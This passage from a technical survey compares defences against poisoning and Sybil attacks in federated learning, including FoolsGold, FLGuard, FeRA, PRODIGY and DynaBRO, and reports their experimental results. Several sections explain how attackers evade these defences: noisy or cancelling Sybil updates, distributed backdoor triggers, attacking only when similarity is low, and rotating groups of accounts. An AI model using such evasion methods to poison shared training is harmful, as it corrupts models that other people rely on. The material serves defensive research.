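If a server applied FoolsGold's rule to these embeddings, it would be training its encoder to remove the near-duplicates that the rule is meant to detect. The server could avoid this by treating clones as positive pairs, but it would first have to know which clients were clones.

Sybils that send identical updates get identical embeddings, whatever the encoder has learned. The danger comes from Sybils that add small individual differences to their updates, because training can make the encoder exaggerate those differences.

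Lee and colleagues use a temperature of τ = 0.01. With this setting, the two ordinary negatives in the example add almost nothing to the loss, while the clone raises it from practically zero to 0.69. But once the clone's similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the loss drops below 0.01. Training therefore separates near-duplicates strongly at first but almost stops once they are slightly apart, so clones can still end up close together.

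FLGuard is also less vulnerable to Sybils being pushed apart than FoolsGold would be, because it divides clients into two groups and keeps the larger one instead of looking for duplicates. Pushing Sybils apart harms it only if some of them move into the honest group. Lee and colleagues measured the final models' accuracy but not the distances between colluding clients' embeddings, so it is unclear how much this happens.

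### How FLGuard works

The server runs two encoders side by side, each looking at a different selection of parameters:

1. It reduces each update to 3,072 values in two ways. One filter keeps the parameters that vary most between clients, and the other picks parameters at random.
2. It scales the values to lie between −1 and 1 without changing their signs.
3. Every *k* rounds, it trains a new encoder for each filter on all the updates from the last *k* rounds. It makes the copies by adding random noise to about a tenth of an update's values.
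4. It passes the current round's updates through the encoders and reduces each embedding to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
5. For each encoder, it divides the clients into two clusters and assumes that the larger one is honest.
6. It averages the updates of clients that both encoders place in the larger cluster, giving each the same weight.

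Lee and colleagues set *k* to 5, so they use encoders trained on rounds 1 to 5 to assess rounds 6 to 10. With a batch of 32 updates, each copy has one positive and 62 negatives. The encoder's output has 3,072 values, as many as its input, so only the principal component analysis reduces the number of values.

Requiring both encoders to agree makes it harder for an attacker to be accepted, but it also excludes more honest clients. If each encoder independently rejected 10% of honest clients, the server would exclude 19% of them. The server always forms two clusters, so it excludes some clients even when nobody is attacking.

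FLGuard pools past updates without recording which client sent them. Two updates that one client sends in different rounds count as separate examples, and the encoder learns to push them apart. A client therefore gains nothing by returning under a new name, but the server also ignores past rejections, even if it has rejected an attacker twenty times. The lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for methods that ignore clients' names also applies to FLGuard.

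### Results and missing comparisons

Lee and colleagues tested FLGuard with 20% malicious clients:

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID and non-IID | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 50 | 50 | 2,000 |
| FEMNIST, non-IID | 3,400 | 60 | 1,500 |

On FEMNIST, each client takes part only about 26 times on average, so individual records would be short anyway.

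All the attacks were untargeted. In Min-Max, the distance from a malicious update to any other update is at most the largest distance between two honest updates. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances in a similar way. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST when attackers could not see the honest clients' updates and did not know the server's aggregation rule. SignGuard is an earlier defence that clusters updates by statistics its designers chose, such as the signs of the values.

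| Attack on FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum | SignGuard | FLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| ALIE | 83.2% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Min-Max | 71.1% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 82.6% |
| Min-Sum | 72.2% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 83.5% |
| Reversed updates | 79.7% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Flipped labels | 80.4% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

FLGuard's main advantage is that it never failed badly. Across the FEMNIST tests, it averaged 83.6% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for SignGuard, which did well against some attacks and failed badly against others. FLGuard's accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 97.3% on MNIST under every attack, and between 68.1% and 74.3% on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging without an attack reached 97.2% on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10. FLGuard was weaker against ALIE, where it had the best accuracy in only eight of 16 cases.

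Lee and colleagues also gave attackers copies of the trained encoders, which they used to find the largest disturbance that would get through. FLGuard lost at most three points of accuracy, so its success did not depend on keeping the encoders secret. However, the server trains its encoders on every recent update, including rejected ones. A patient attacker might send updates designed to distort the next encoder, which differs from the attack they tested.

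The tests provide little evidence about Sybils that disguise themselves. In the attacks that manipulate updates directly, malicious clients add a common disturbance to an average of honest updates. Under the published formula, they all send the same vector, so the encoder cannot separate them. Sybils with small individual differences would better test whether contrastive training hides collusion. Backdoors would also need separate tests.

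FLGuard also assumes an honest majority in each round. It withstood 40% malicious clients on FEMNIST, but if most of the clients sampled in a round happened to be malicious, it would tend to keep them and discard the honest ones. It has no record of clients' behaviour in earlier rounds that it could use to correct the mistake.

None of the experiments ran the same filters and clustering without the trained encoders, so it is hard to know how much the contrastive training helped. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. Röder and colleagues used contrastive learning for a different purpose, to identify organisations facing the same cyberattack campaign. Each of ten clients trained partly on a contrastive loss that drew together network traffic matching known threats, and the server clustered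 the clients' updates by cosine similarity. The clusters revealed campaigns, but mainly because the clients had different data. Röder and colleagues consider designing an encoder that improves on this an open problem. The comparison with FLGuard is loose, since their clients were all honest and only 1% to 2% of the traffic in their main dataset matched a known threat.

### Contrastive trust scores

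A contrastive loss can also train the trust scores. In *Trust-Aware Client Scoring in Federated Learning via Contrastive Attention and Representation Clustering*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua (Sarkhosh, 2026), each client summarises its local data in one vector and sends it along with its update. The server clusters these vectors and passes them through an attention module, a network that compares every client with all the others and gives each a trust score between 0 and 1. The server then excludes clients whose scores fall below a threshold and averages the updates from the rest.

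The loss has no positive copies and is not NT-Xent. It adjusts the scores in four ways:

- Similar clients should have similar scores, and dissimilar clients should have different ones.
- Two similar clients earn a reward for high scores if both belong to large clusters.
- Two very similar clients incur a penalty for high scores if either belongs to a small cluster.
- Any client in a small cluster incurs a further penalty for a high score.

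A cluster counts as large if it has more than half as many members as the largest one. The third rule resembles FoolsGold, but only for small groups. If Sybils formed the largest cluster, the second rule would reward them for agreeing. Honest clients with rare data could end up in a small cluster and lose trust.

Sarkhosh tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of photographed traffic signs, with two or four malicious clients. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, four clients corrupted 90% of their data, altering both images and labels. The method reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for MultiKrum, 26.9% for plain averaging and 20.5% for FoolsGold. Across the six tests, its accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below MultiKrum's to 1.5 points above. The published accuracy curves cover only five rounds.

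In all six tests, every malicious client scored lower than every honest one. A threshold of 0.5 never excluded an honest client, but in the two tests with milder label flipping, the reported F1 score of 0.67 implies that it missed one of the two attackers. The lack of false alarms depends on an attacker being present, because the server rescales the scores in each round so that the lowest is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1. In a federation with only honest clients, at least one would score 0 and be excluded.

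The settings are also hard to choose without knowing which clients are malicious. Sarkhosh had the language model GPT-5 suggest 25 combinations and used that knowledge to keep the one that best separated honest from malicious clients. A real server would not have this information, so it could not detect a poor choice, such as one combination that gave malicious clients an average score of 0.80 and honest ones 0.35.

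The clients in these tests poisoned their data but otherwise followed the protocol, so their vectors accurately summarised the poisoned data. An adversary that didn't follow the protocol could send a vector from a clean dataset with a poisoned update. The method also keeps no history of trust. Sarkhosh lists trust that develops over rounds as future work.

### Looking inside the client's model: FeRA and FedRACE

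A server can run a client's model itself instead of relying on the client's own summary. In FeRA, proposed by Obioma and colleagues, the server keeps 64 images and records how each client's model represents them in the layer just before the classifier. It subtracts the global model's representation of the same images and measures how much the difference varies from image to image. Obioma and colleagues found less variation in backdoored models than in honest clients' models, which they attribute to the attacker's need for the trigger to work reliably.

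FeRA reduces a client's weight to a tenth if, within a round, its variation and its alignment with the global model are both in the lower half of clients and its similarity to its closest match is in the top 40%. If these properties were independent, one honest client in ten would meet all three conditions by chance. A second filter catches updates whose variation is far above the median, a sign that the attacker has enlarged them.

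FeRA (Federated Representative-Attention) trains no attention module, despite its name, and uses no contrastive learning. It recalculates everything from scratch each round and treats clients as anonymous.

Obioma and colleagues tested FeRA on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious and ten taking part in each round. Neurotoxin, a backdoor designed to persist, succeeded 1.7% of the time on average across Dirichlet parameters (α) from 0.2 to 0.7, compared with 72.5% under FoolsGold. With more uneven data (α = 0.1), the success rate of one backdoor rose to 18.7%. An attacker that adapted to FeRA's measures reached a success rate of 10.9% on CIFAR-10.

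The defence depended heavily on which layer it used. With the layer before the classifier, Neurotoxin succeeded 1.4% of the time. A middle layer raised this to 10.6%, and combining early, middle and late layers raised it to 92.8%. The extra information made the defence useless because ordinary differences between honest clients obscured the signal. This is a good reason to learn a representation, but an encoder trained to preserve every difference could have the same problem.

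*FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) comes closer to contrastive learning. It applies to federations in which clients share a large pre-trained model, keep most of it fixed and train only a small final part. According to a presentation of the work by Du, Yan and Yang, an added layer learns from a triplet loss, which pulls two examples of the same class together and pushes a third, from another class, away. This loss is related to NT-Xent, but it separates classes of data, such as cats and dogs, and does not compare clients.

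The server then tests the final part of each client's model on a typical representation of every class and measures how far its predictions are from the expected answers. It chooses a cut-off that keeps the estimated error rate low and repeats the test on random subsets, flagging clients that fail in more than half of them. On three image datasets, Yan and colleagues detected up to 99.3% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of honest ones. As described, the method uses no record of a client's earlier rounds.

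### Following one client over several rounds

An encoder could learn from a client's history if the server treated two updates that the same client sent in different rounds as a positive pair. FLGuard treats such updates as negatives. With positive pairs, the encoder would learn to ignore the noise of random batches and keep whatever stays constant in a client's updates, which largely reflects what is distinctive about its data.

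A client that suddenly departs from this fingerprint may have turned malicious, or an attacker may have taken over its device. Like FLARE's consistency score, this check would not detect a client that poisons its data from the first round.

If two Sybils had the same dataset, the loss would train the encoder to separate them even though they have no lasting difference. If the encoder kept confusing two accounts long after it had learned to distinguish the others, the same attacker might control both, or they might be honest clients with very similar data.

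Contrastive training requires stable identities from the start. If a client changes its name every round, the server never gets two updates under the same name to pair, and it would wrongly treat the client's updates as coming from different clients. Even honest clients could be hard to pair in a large federation. On FEMNIST, where 60 of 3,400 clients take part in each round, a client's updates would be about 57 rounds apart on average, and the global model would have changed in the meantime.

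There is little evidence on whether the idea works. A short search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no defence that trains an encoder on pairs of this kind, though some may exist. Other recent defences use simpler comparisons. In each round, *STAR-FL* (2026) applies principal component analysis to the clients' final-layer updates and clusters them. It then examines each cluster further because the smaller one may contain the honest clients' updates. FLGuard does not account for this possibility.

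*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks individual clients through the training loss each one reports. When a client's loss departs abruptly from its earlier trend, the server reduces that client's weight for several rounds. In the published test, the malicious client was detectable because it manipulated the losses it reported. An attacker that reported plausible losses while poisoning its updates would not show this deviation.

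## Do Sybils resemble one another more than honest clients do?

FoolsGold and CONTRA penalise clients for sending similar updates, which makes sense only if Sybils resemble one another more than honest clients do. Honest clients with similar data can break this assumption, and so can Sybils that disguise their updates.

FoolsGold depends on the gap in similarity between Sybils and honest clients, because it divides all weights by the largest. If κ = 1 and the most distinctive client has a similarity of *h* to its closest match, another client keeps its full weight when its own highest similarity (after pardoning) is below 1 − 0.622(1 − *h*), and loses all of it above 1 − 0.378(1 − *h*). For *h* = 0.2 these limits are 0.50 and 0.70, and for *h* = 0.5 they are 0.69 and 0.81. The same limits apply if the most distinctive client is a Sybil.

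### Honest clients with similar data

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on data that overlapped to different degrees, using ten honest clients and five Sybils that labelled one class as another. Each honest client's data ranged from a single class to a uniform sample of all ten. The Sybils' data ranged from entirely mislabelled images to a uniform sample in which only the attacked class, about a tenth of the images, had false labels. Five levels for each group gave 25 combinations on each dataset, MNIST and VGGFace2. Fung and colleagues report attack rates below 1% throughout, although they plot one VGGFace2 result at 1.2%.

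In the five of the 25 combinations where the Sybils held uniform samples, the attack was probably too weak to test the defence. The honest clients had about twice as many true examples of the attacked class as the Sybils had false ones, so plain averaging might have resisted the attack too. In the other 20, there were between 1.6 and 5 false examples for every true one, so the low attack rates are good evidence that FoolsGold stopped the Sybils.

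However, a defence can keep the attack rate low while discarding honest updates along with malicious ones. Fung and colleagues did not report accuracy for these combinations, and Awan and colleagues later found that FoolsGold lost accuracy when honest clients' data overlapped. In one of the original tests, on KDDCup with a single attacker, FoolsGold had also wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker.

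Honest updates tend to be most alike early in training, when every client is correcting the same large errors. FoolsGold weights early and recent rounds equally in its history, so this early similarity fades slowly.

### Differences that cancel out

Fung and colleagues describe a trade-off between looking different and attacking effectively, which holds if every update has a fixed length. But FoolsGold ignores length, and the server adds the updates together, so differences between two Sybils can cancel in the sum. The attack then keeps its full strength even though the two updates look unrelated. Bringing the pair's similarity down to zero this way makes each update only about 41% longer, which a check on length could easily miss.

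FoolsGold's importance filter is meant to stop this attack, and Fung and colleagues tested it on MNIST. The attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters, but its success rate was close to zero when the server compared only the most important ones, fewer than 10% of the total. At 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest clients looked alike on so few parameters. Weighting each parameter by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off.

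The filter does not address differences in parameters that matter to the model. These differences can also cancel in the sum if the server gives the Sybils equal weight. In their conclusion, Fung and colleagues say that FoolsGold does not defend well against some attacks, including coordinated ones.

### An attacker with no accomplices

Fung and colleagues suggest running MultiKrum alongside FoolsGold to catch lone attackers. They tested this on MNIST with five label-flipping Sybils and one other client that attempted model replacement, an attack that tries to move the model all the way to the attacker's target in a single update. FoolsGold alone did not stop the single client. With MultiKrum alone, set to expect one attacker, the Sybils overpowered the honest clients. The two defences together stopped both attacks.

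This was a fairly easy test for MultiKrum, because model replacement usually requires an abnormally large update. An attacker that sends updates of ordinary size is harder to distinguish from an honest client with unusual data, although Awan and colleagues found that MultiKrum also helped CONTRA against a lone label-flipping client. With MultiKrum, the operator must again estimate the number of attackers, in this case those acting alone.

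### Three kinds of Sybil among ten hospitals

The hospital study by Tertulino and colleagues is a useful test of the assumption because it compares several defences against different kinds of Sybil. It used 546,028 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, and 2.16% of them ended in death. A small neural network with 4,225 parameters predicted death from seven variables, including age, type of insurance and number of diagnoses. In one of the random divisions of the data, the ten simulated hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, and death rates between 0.11% and 10.5%.

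Training under attack lasted 50 rounds, and every client took part in each one. From round 10, the adversary added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, making up between 17% and 60% of the clients. The Sybils came in three kinds:

- **Identical Sybils** all sent the same random vector.
- **Noisy Sybils** sent a shared random vector plus individual random noise.
- **Label-flipping Sybils** trained on 5,000 real records each, with the outcomes inverted.

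The study compared plain averaging with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, norm clipping and FoolsGold. Norm clipping shortens any update longer than the round's median length. The study ran FoolsGold with its update histories, pardoning and logit function, but without its importance filter.

#### Identical Sybils

Two identical Sybils reduced the AUC of plain averaging to 0.826, and five reduced it to 0.568. The median still scored 0.892 with five Sybils, but it failed with ten or more, as did the trimmed mean and Krum. Norm clipping scored 0.880 with ten Sybils because it shortened their very long vectors. With 15, the median length was a Sybil's, and the score fell to 0.435.

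FoolsGold scored 0.888 regardless of the number of Sybils, compared with 0.889 without an attack. The Sybils' histories had a similarity of exactly 1, so the server gave them no weight from the first round of the attack.

#### How noise lowers similarity

A noisy Sybil sends *v* + σ*ε*, where *v* is the shared vector, *ε* is its own random noise, about as long as *v*, and σ sets the amount of noise. For a single round, the earlier formula for two Sybils with a shared push and independent noise then gives an expected cosine similarity of

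1 / (1 + σ²)

The table shows the AUC with ten Sybils, half of all clients.

| Sybils | Expected similarity | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| Noisy, σ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Noisy, σ = 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Noisy, σ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |

No single noise level defeated all three rules. Krum compares distances, and even σ = 0.1 puts the Sybils about 9 units apart, evidently further than the honest hospitals were from one another. The median did better at σ = 1 because the noise partly cancelled out. FoolsGold resisted the Sybils at the two lower noise levels but not at σ = 1. The study tested nothing between σ = 0.3 and σ = 1, so it does not show where FoolsGold begins to fail.

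With σ = 1, five Sybils reduced FoolsGold's AUC to 0.464. In round 10 they had about a third of the total weight, the same as if all 15 clients were weighted equally, but by round 26 they had all of it. Tertulino and colleagues explain that the honest hospitals had become more alike than the Sybils because the hospitals' updates shared the same clinical signal. If the Sybils' similarity is 0.5 and no client's is lower, the limits given earlier imply that an honest hospital loses weight once its similarity passes 0.69 and has none above 0.81.

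The honest hospitals in this study may have been unusually alike. They were created by randomly dividing one hospital system's records, so they differed mainly in size and death rate. Each hospital then rebalanced its training data between deaths and survivals, which should have removed much of the difference in death rates. Separate hospitals with their own patients and record-keeping might send more varied updates.

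#### Why memory did not help

FoolsGold uses its history to average out noise, yet the noisy Sybils escaped detection for 17 rounds. If each Sybil had added new noise to the shared vector in every round, then by the same formula with σ = 1, the similarity of their histories would have risen from 0.50 in the first round of the attack to 0.94 by round 26, which should have made the Sybils easier to detect.

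The similarity would have stayed at 0.50 if each Sybil had kept the same noise in every round, because summing identical updates changes only their length. It would also have stayed at 0.50 if the Sybils had drawn a new shared vector and new noise each round, because both parts would then grow at the same rate. Tertulino and colleagues do not say which they did or discuss why the histories failed to remove the noise. They have released their code, which should show which method they used.

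Summing probably made the honest hospitals look more alike, since it averaged out their random differences and kept the signal they shared. The attack may also have reinforced itself. As the Sybils gained weight and damaged the model, the honest hospitals' updates would have become more similar because they were all correcting the same damage.

#### What the attacker is trying to do

The noisy Sybils only needed to ruin the model, which almost any large random change does, so they had little need to push it in the same direction. Sybils with a specific goal have less freedom to differ. FoolsGold scored 0.893 against five label-flipping Sybils and 0.892 against ten, and these Sybils always had less than 4% of the total weight. Norm clipping scored 0.737 and 0.202 because the Sybils' updates were of ordinary length.

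This result fits the limited claim that Fung and colleagues made for FoolsGold. They also left oversized updates to a separate check. The noisy Sybils' vectors were far larger than honest updates, so rejecting them outright would probably have stopped the attack. Clipping them might not have, because clipping leaves an update's direction unchanged and FoolsGold compares directions.

The hospital study did not add noise to the label-flipping Sybils, which would have been a harder test. Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues found in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks* that a label-flipping attack with enough added noise defeats FoolsGold on MNIST.

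### Backdoors divided among several clients

Sybils with the same goal can train on different data. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, in which four attackers each train on a different piece of a trigger pattern. All four teach the model to give the same wrong answer, and the complete pattern then produces that answer even though no attacker trained on it.

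In one MNIST test by Xie and colleagues, the complete pattern still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a backdoor planted in the usual way. They also report that the distributed attack was more effective against FoolsGold and against an aggregation rule based on the geometric median. They attribute this to the smaller patterns being harder to notice.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that the original experiments compared four attackers with one. To separate the effect of adding attackers from that of dividing the trigger, they also gave the complete trigger to all four attackers, in a study of 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the backdoor's average success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had been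 tuned equally. In a partial replication of one of the original experiments, four attackers with the divided trigger retained 8.5 points more success after 100 rounds than a single attacker, and four with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more.

The original comparison is especially hard to interpret for FoolsGold because FoolsGold has trouble with a single attacker anyway, so the results cannot show whether dividing the trigger made the attackers' updates less similar. Lian and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, but the aggregation defences they tested, including MultiKrum, filtered out updates with divided and complete triggers about equally.

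They also found that the attackers had in effect planted several backdoors. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. All these backdoors produce the same answer, so the attackers' updates may still resemble one another in the output layer, the only layer FoolsGold compares in a deep network. Comparing the similarity of four attackers' updates with and without dividing the trigger would show whether they do.

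### Penalising both outliers and near-copies: PRODIGY

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combined Krum's preference for updates that agree with a penalty for near-copies like FoolsGold's. Their server prefers updates that are fairly close to the others but not suspiciously close. It needs to know *f*, the number of malicious clients, which must be less than half of all *N* clients. In each round it takes these steps:

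1. It ranks the other clients by their distance from each client's update.
2. It calculates a proximity score, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared distances to the other clients, leaving out the nearest *f* − 1 and the farthest *f*.
3. It calculates a dissimilarity score from the client's update and its *f* − 1 nearest neighbours, by dividing the spread of these updates by the length of their average.
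4. It multiplies the two scores, discards the *f* clients with the lowest results and averages the rest in proportion to their scores.

With ten clients and *f* = 3, for example, the proximity score uses the third- to sixth-nearest neighbours, so three Sybils that send the same update cannot raise their proximity scores by being close to one another. The spread within their group is zero, so each gets a dissimilarity score of zero and the server discards all three.

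Ergisi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and the data split very unevenly between clients (α = 0.1). They compared it with five robust aggregation rules, including the median and Krum, each strengthened by first averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. The table shows accuracy when clients took ten training steps per round without momentum.

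| Attack | Plain averaging | Best of the five other rules | PRODIGY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 77.1% | 74.7% |
| ALIE | 14.5% | 23.7% | 66.1% |
| Flipped labels | 58.8% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| Reversed updates | 10.0% | 69.4% | 61.5% |

PRODIGY's large advantage was against ALIE. In this version of the attack, all malicious clients sent the same vector, which is the easiest case for a rule that penalises near-copies. The experiments did not test ALIE with different noise for each client, or compare PRODIGY with FoolsGold.

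PRODIGY was weak against attackers that each reversed the update they had computed from their own data. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so these attackers resembled one another exactly as much as honest clients with the same data would have. With 20 clients, six of them attacking in this way, PRODIGY's accuracy fell to 36.9%, compared with 42.8% to 47.5% for the other rules.

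Ergisi and colleagues observed that a malicious update could be closer to an honest update than another honest update was. Using both scores therefore still depends on honest and malicious clients differing in how much they resemble their own group.

### Testing the assumption in a particular federation

The assumption is most likely to hold when several Sybils pursue one specific goal, train on similar poisoned data and send updates of limited length, while honest clients hold clearly different data. It is least likely to hold when honest clients have similar data and the attacker only wants to damage the model, or can write each update directly. An operator can test a particular federation before relying on the assumption:

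1. Run a pilot with clients known to be honest, and record each client's highest similarity to any other. Use the same parameters and the same length of history as the planned defence.
2. Add simulated Sybils to a copy of the system, and have them attempt the attacks that would do the most harm. Begin with identical Sybils, then make their updates increasingly different within any length limit the server enforces.
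3. At each level of disguise, measure how much weight the Sybils keep, how much the honest clients lose and whether the attack succeeds. Repeat the attack with plain averaging to check that it would have worked without the defence.
4. Repeat the measurements later in training, because honest clients' histories can become more alike over time.

The limits given earlier can be used as a test for FoolsGold with κ = 1. If the most distinctive honest client has a similarity of 0.2 to its closest match, the other honest clients should stay below 0.50, and Sybils should stay above 0.70 at every level of disguise at which the attack would still work with plain averaging. If Sybils can fall below 0.70 and still carry out the attack, relying on the assumption does not protect that federation.

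## Do malicious clients behave the same way in every round?

A record of a client's updates is useful only if past behaviour helps predict the next update. MUD-HoG assumes that malicious clients attack in every round, while FLDetector assumes that their updates are less predictable than honest ones. Attackers can violate the first assumption by attacking only occasionally or taking turns, and the second by making their updates steadier than those of honest clients.

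Some attacks also need to last for only part of training. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, five Sybils joined ten honest MNIST clients and wasted everyone's computing time by keeping the model from meeting the usual conditions for ending training. The Sybils could then stop attacking, suddenly or gradually, and let training finish.

### Sybils that wait for their similarity to fall

FoolsGold compares the sums of clients' past updates, and Sybils that share their updates with each other can make the same comparison. On MNIST, Fung and colleagues tested two Sybils that sent a poisoned update only when the similarity of their histories was below a threshold *M*. The Sybils also added perturbations that cancelled out in the sum, and the server used FoolsGold's importance filter against these.

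FoolsGold always detected the attack when *M* was above 0.27. A cosine similarity of 0.27 is an angle of about 74 degrees, so the Sybils had to keep their histories nearly perpendicular to avoid detection. This limit is stricter than FoolsGold's formula suggests, since clients with a similarity below 0.378 keep their full weight if some honest client resembles no other client. One likely reason is that each poisoned update raised the Sybils' similarity again after they had checked it.

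A lower threshold hides the Sybils better but makes them poison less often. If they poison in a quarter of the rounds, the attacker needs four Sybils to match the influence of each honest client whose data contradict the attack. The attacker does not know how many such clients there are, so the best threshold is hard to find. But an attacker with plenty of accounts can choose a low threshold and use more Sybils than necessary, and Fung and colleagues acknowledge that this can defeat FoolsGold. Their estimate comes from a test with only two Sybils. With more Sybils, each has more accounts it might resemble, so it may have to wait longer between attacks.

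Attacking less often does not always weaken an attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* includes a test on CIFAR-10 in which 20 of 100 clients planted a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was 68% when these clients attacked in every round, and 73% when they attacked in every fifth round and behaved honestly in the other 80%. It fell to 12% when they attacked in every tenth round.

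### How long a server should remember

Suppose a trust score is a moving average with γ = 0.8, so the newest verdict has a weight of 0.2. A client with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.8 after one bad round, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. A client with a score of 0 recovers at the same speed, reaching 0.49 after three good rounds. The table compares this with larger values of γ. The last column gives the standard deviation of an honest client's score if the server's test wrongly flags 10% of that client's updates at random.

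| γ | Score after three bad rounds, starting from 1 | Bad rounds to fall from 1 to below 0.5, or good rounds to rise from 0 to above 0.5 | Variation in an honest client's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 14 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 69 | 0.02 |

With γ = 0.99, a client with a perfect record can attack in 69 consecutive rounds before its score falls below 0.5. With γ = 0.8, it can attack in only four, but it needs only four good rounds to climb from 0 to above 0.5.

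A longer memory makes it easier to detect a client that attacks rarely but never stops. Suppose a client attacks in a fifth of its rounds, at random, and the server flags every attack and 10% of the client's honest updates. Whatever the value of γ, its score averages 0.72, compared with 0.90 for an honest client. With γ = 0.8, the two clients' scores overlap too much for any threshold to separate them reliably. With γ = 0.99, they hardly overlap, and a threshold of about 0.8 would work. A threshold of 0.5 would miss this attacker in the long run, because most of the server's verdicts on it are good.

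### Losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly

A server can make trust fall faster than it rises, as FLARE does, so that a few good rounds do not cancel the penalty for an attack. If *Fast, Private, and Protected* used a penalty rate of 0.5 and a recovery rate of 1.05, one bad round would halve a client's reputation, and the client would need 15 good rounds to recover. A client that received a bad verdict in more than about one round in 15 would lose reputation over time.

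Honest clients can exceed that limit too. With these rates, an honest client whose updates the server wrongly flags 10% of the time would eventually lose almost all its reputation. FLARE's rule is more lenient, since a client loses reputation over time only if more than 25% of its verdicts are bad. Yet when Shrestha and Joshi tested peer-relative screening on very uneven data, the server rejected 23% of honest updates. If a server used FLARE's rule with a test that inaccurate, honest clients rejected slightly more often than average would keep losing reputation.

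Clients with unusual data are most at risk of such repeated rejections. Honest clients lose reputation when they share a round with an attacker. *Fast, Private, and Protected* describes this loss as momentary, but it is momentary only if bad rounds are rare enough for honest clients to recover in between. A minimum score would keep honest clients from losing all influence, but attackers would also keep that minimum.

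### Attackers that take turns

An adversary with 50 Sybils can divide them into five groups of ten and have one group attack in each round. Every round then has ten attackers, although each account attacks only once every five rounds. If the server flags every attack and uses a moving average with γ = 0.8, each account's score settles into a cycle between 0.70 and 0.88. A server that excludes clients only when their scores fall below 0.5 would never exclude any of them.

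The group of malicious clients can change between rounds, a setting that Dorfman, Yehya and Levy studied in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*. Attackers may deliberately change which clients misbehave to avoid detection, a software update may open or close a security hole, or unreliable machines may fail for a while and recover. If a server relies on a long record, a client's earlier misbehaviour can still affect training after the client has become honest.

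In one experiment on MNIST, eight of 17 clients reversed their updates. At fixed intervals, a new random group of eight became malicious. The server used the trimmed mean, and clients used worker momentum with parameter β. With β = 0.99, which in effect averages each client's gradients over the last 100 rounds, training failed when the group changed every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, which averages over about ten, training still worked well when the group changed every 20 rounds.

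Their own method, DynaBRO, reduces noise within a round, so it does not need a long record. Most rounds require only a few gradients from each client, but some require many:

1. The server draws a number *J*, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients for the same model, using different data.
3. The server applies a robust aggregation rule three times: to one gradient per client, to each client's average over half of its gradients, and to each client's average over all of them. Call the results *g*₀, *g*(half) and *g*(all).
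4. It updates the model using *g*₀ + 2ᴶ (*g*(all) − *g*(half)).

The factor 2ᴶ compensates for the rarity of large *J*. Averaged over many draws, the result equals what the server would get from very large batches, which have little noise to hide an attack. If training lasts 10,000 rounds, each client computes about 13 gradients per round on average. The server uses *g*₀ alone if 2ᴶ exceeds the number of rounds, or if *g*(all) and *g*(half) differ too much, which may mean that a client turned malicious partway through the round.

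The method's guarantee is no weaker when clients switch between honest and malicious behaviour from one round to the next. If they also switch during rounds, training still converges at nearly the usual rate as long as this happens in no more than roughly √*T* of *T* rounds. The proof assumes IID data and an honest majority at all times.

In the MNIST test, DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable however often the group changed. Dorfman and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10, where each of 25 clients could turn malicious at random for a fixed number of rounds. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when few clients were malicious at once, but DynaBRO did much better when more were malicious, sometimes a majority. A short memory may therefore be enough if attacks are brief and rare.

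### Past weights with a check on the current update

A server can also keep a record but let it count only when the current update passes a test. Molodtsov and colleagues do this in a method called Bant, which allows the malicious clients to be different in every round. The server measures how much each client's gradient would reduce the loss on its own trial data, and revises the client's weight:

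*w*ᵢ(new) = (1 − β) *w*ᵢ(old) + β *q*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the client's share of the total improvement in that round, with harmful gradients counting as zero, and β is the weight of the newest round. The server then ignores every gradient that would not reduce the trial loss, however good the client's record is. A trusted client that turns malicious therefore loses its influence at once if the attack is detectable on the trial data. It also recovers quickly, since with β = 0.2 one bad round reduces its weight by only a fifth.

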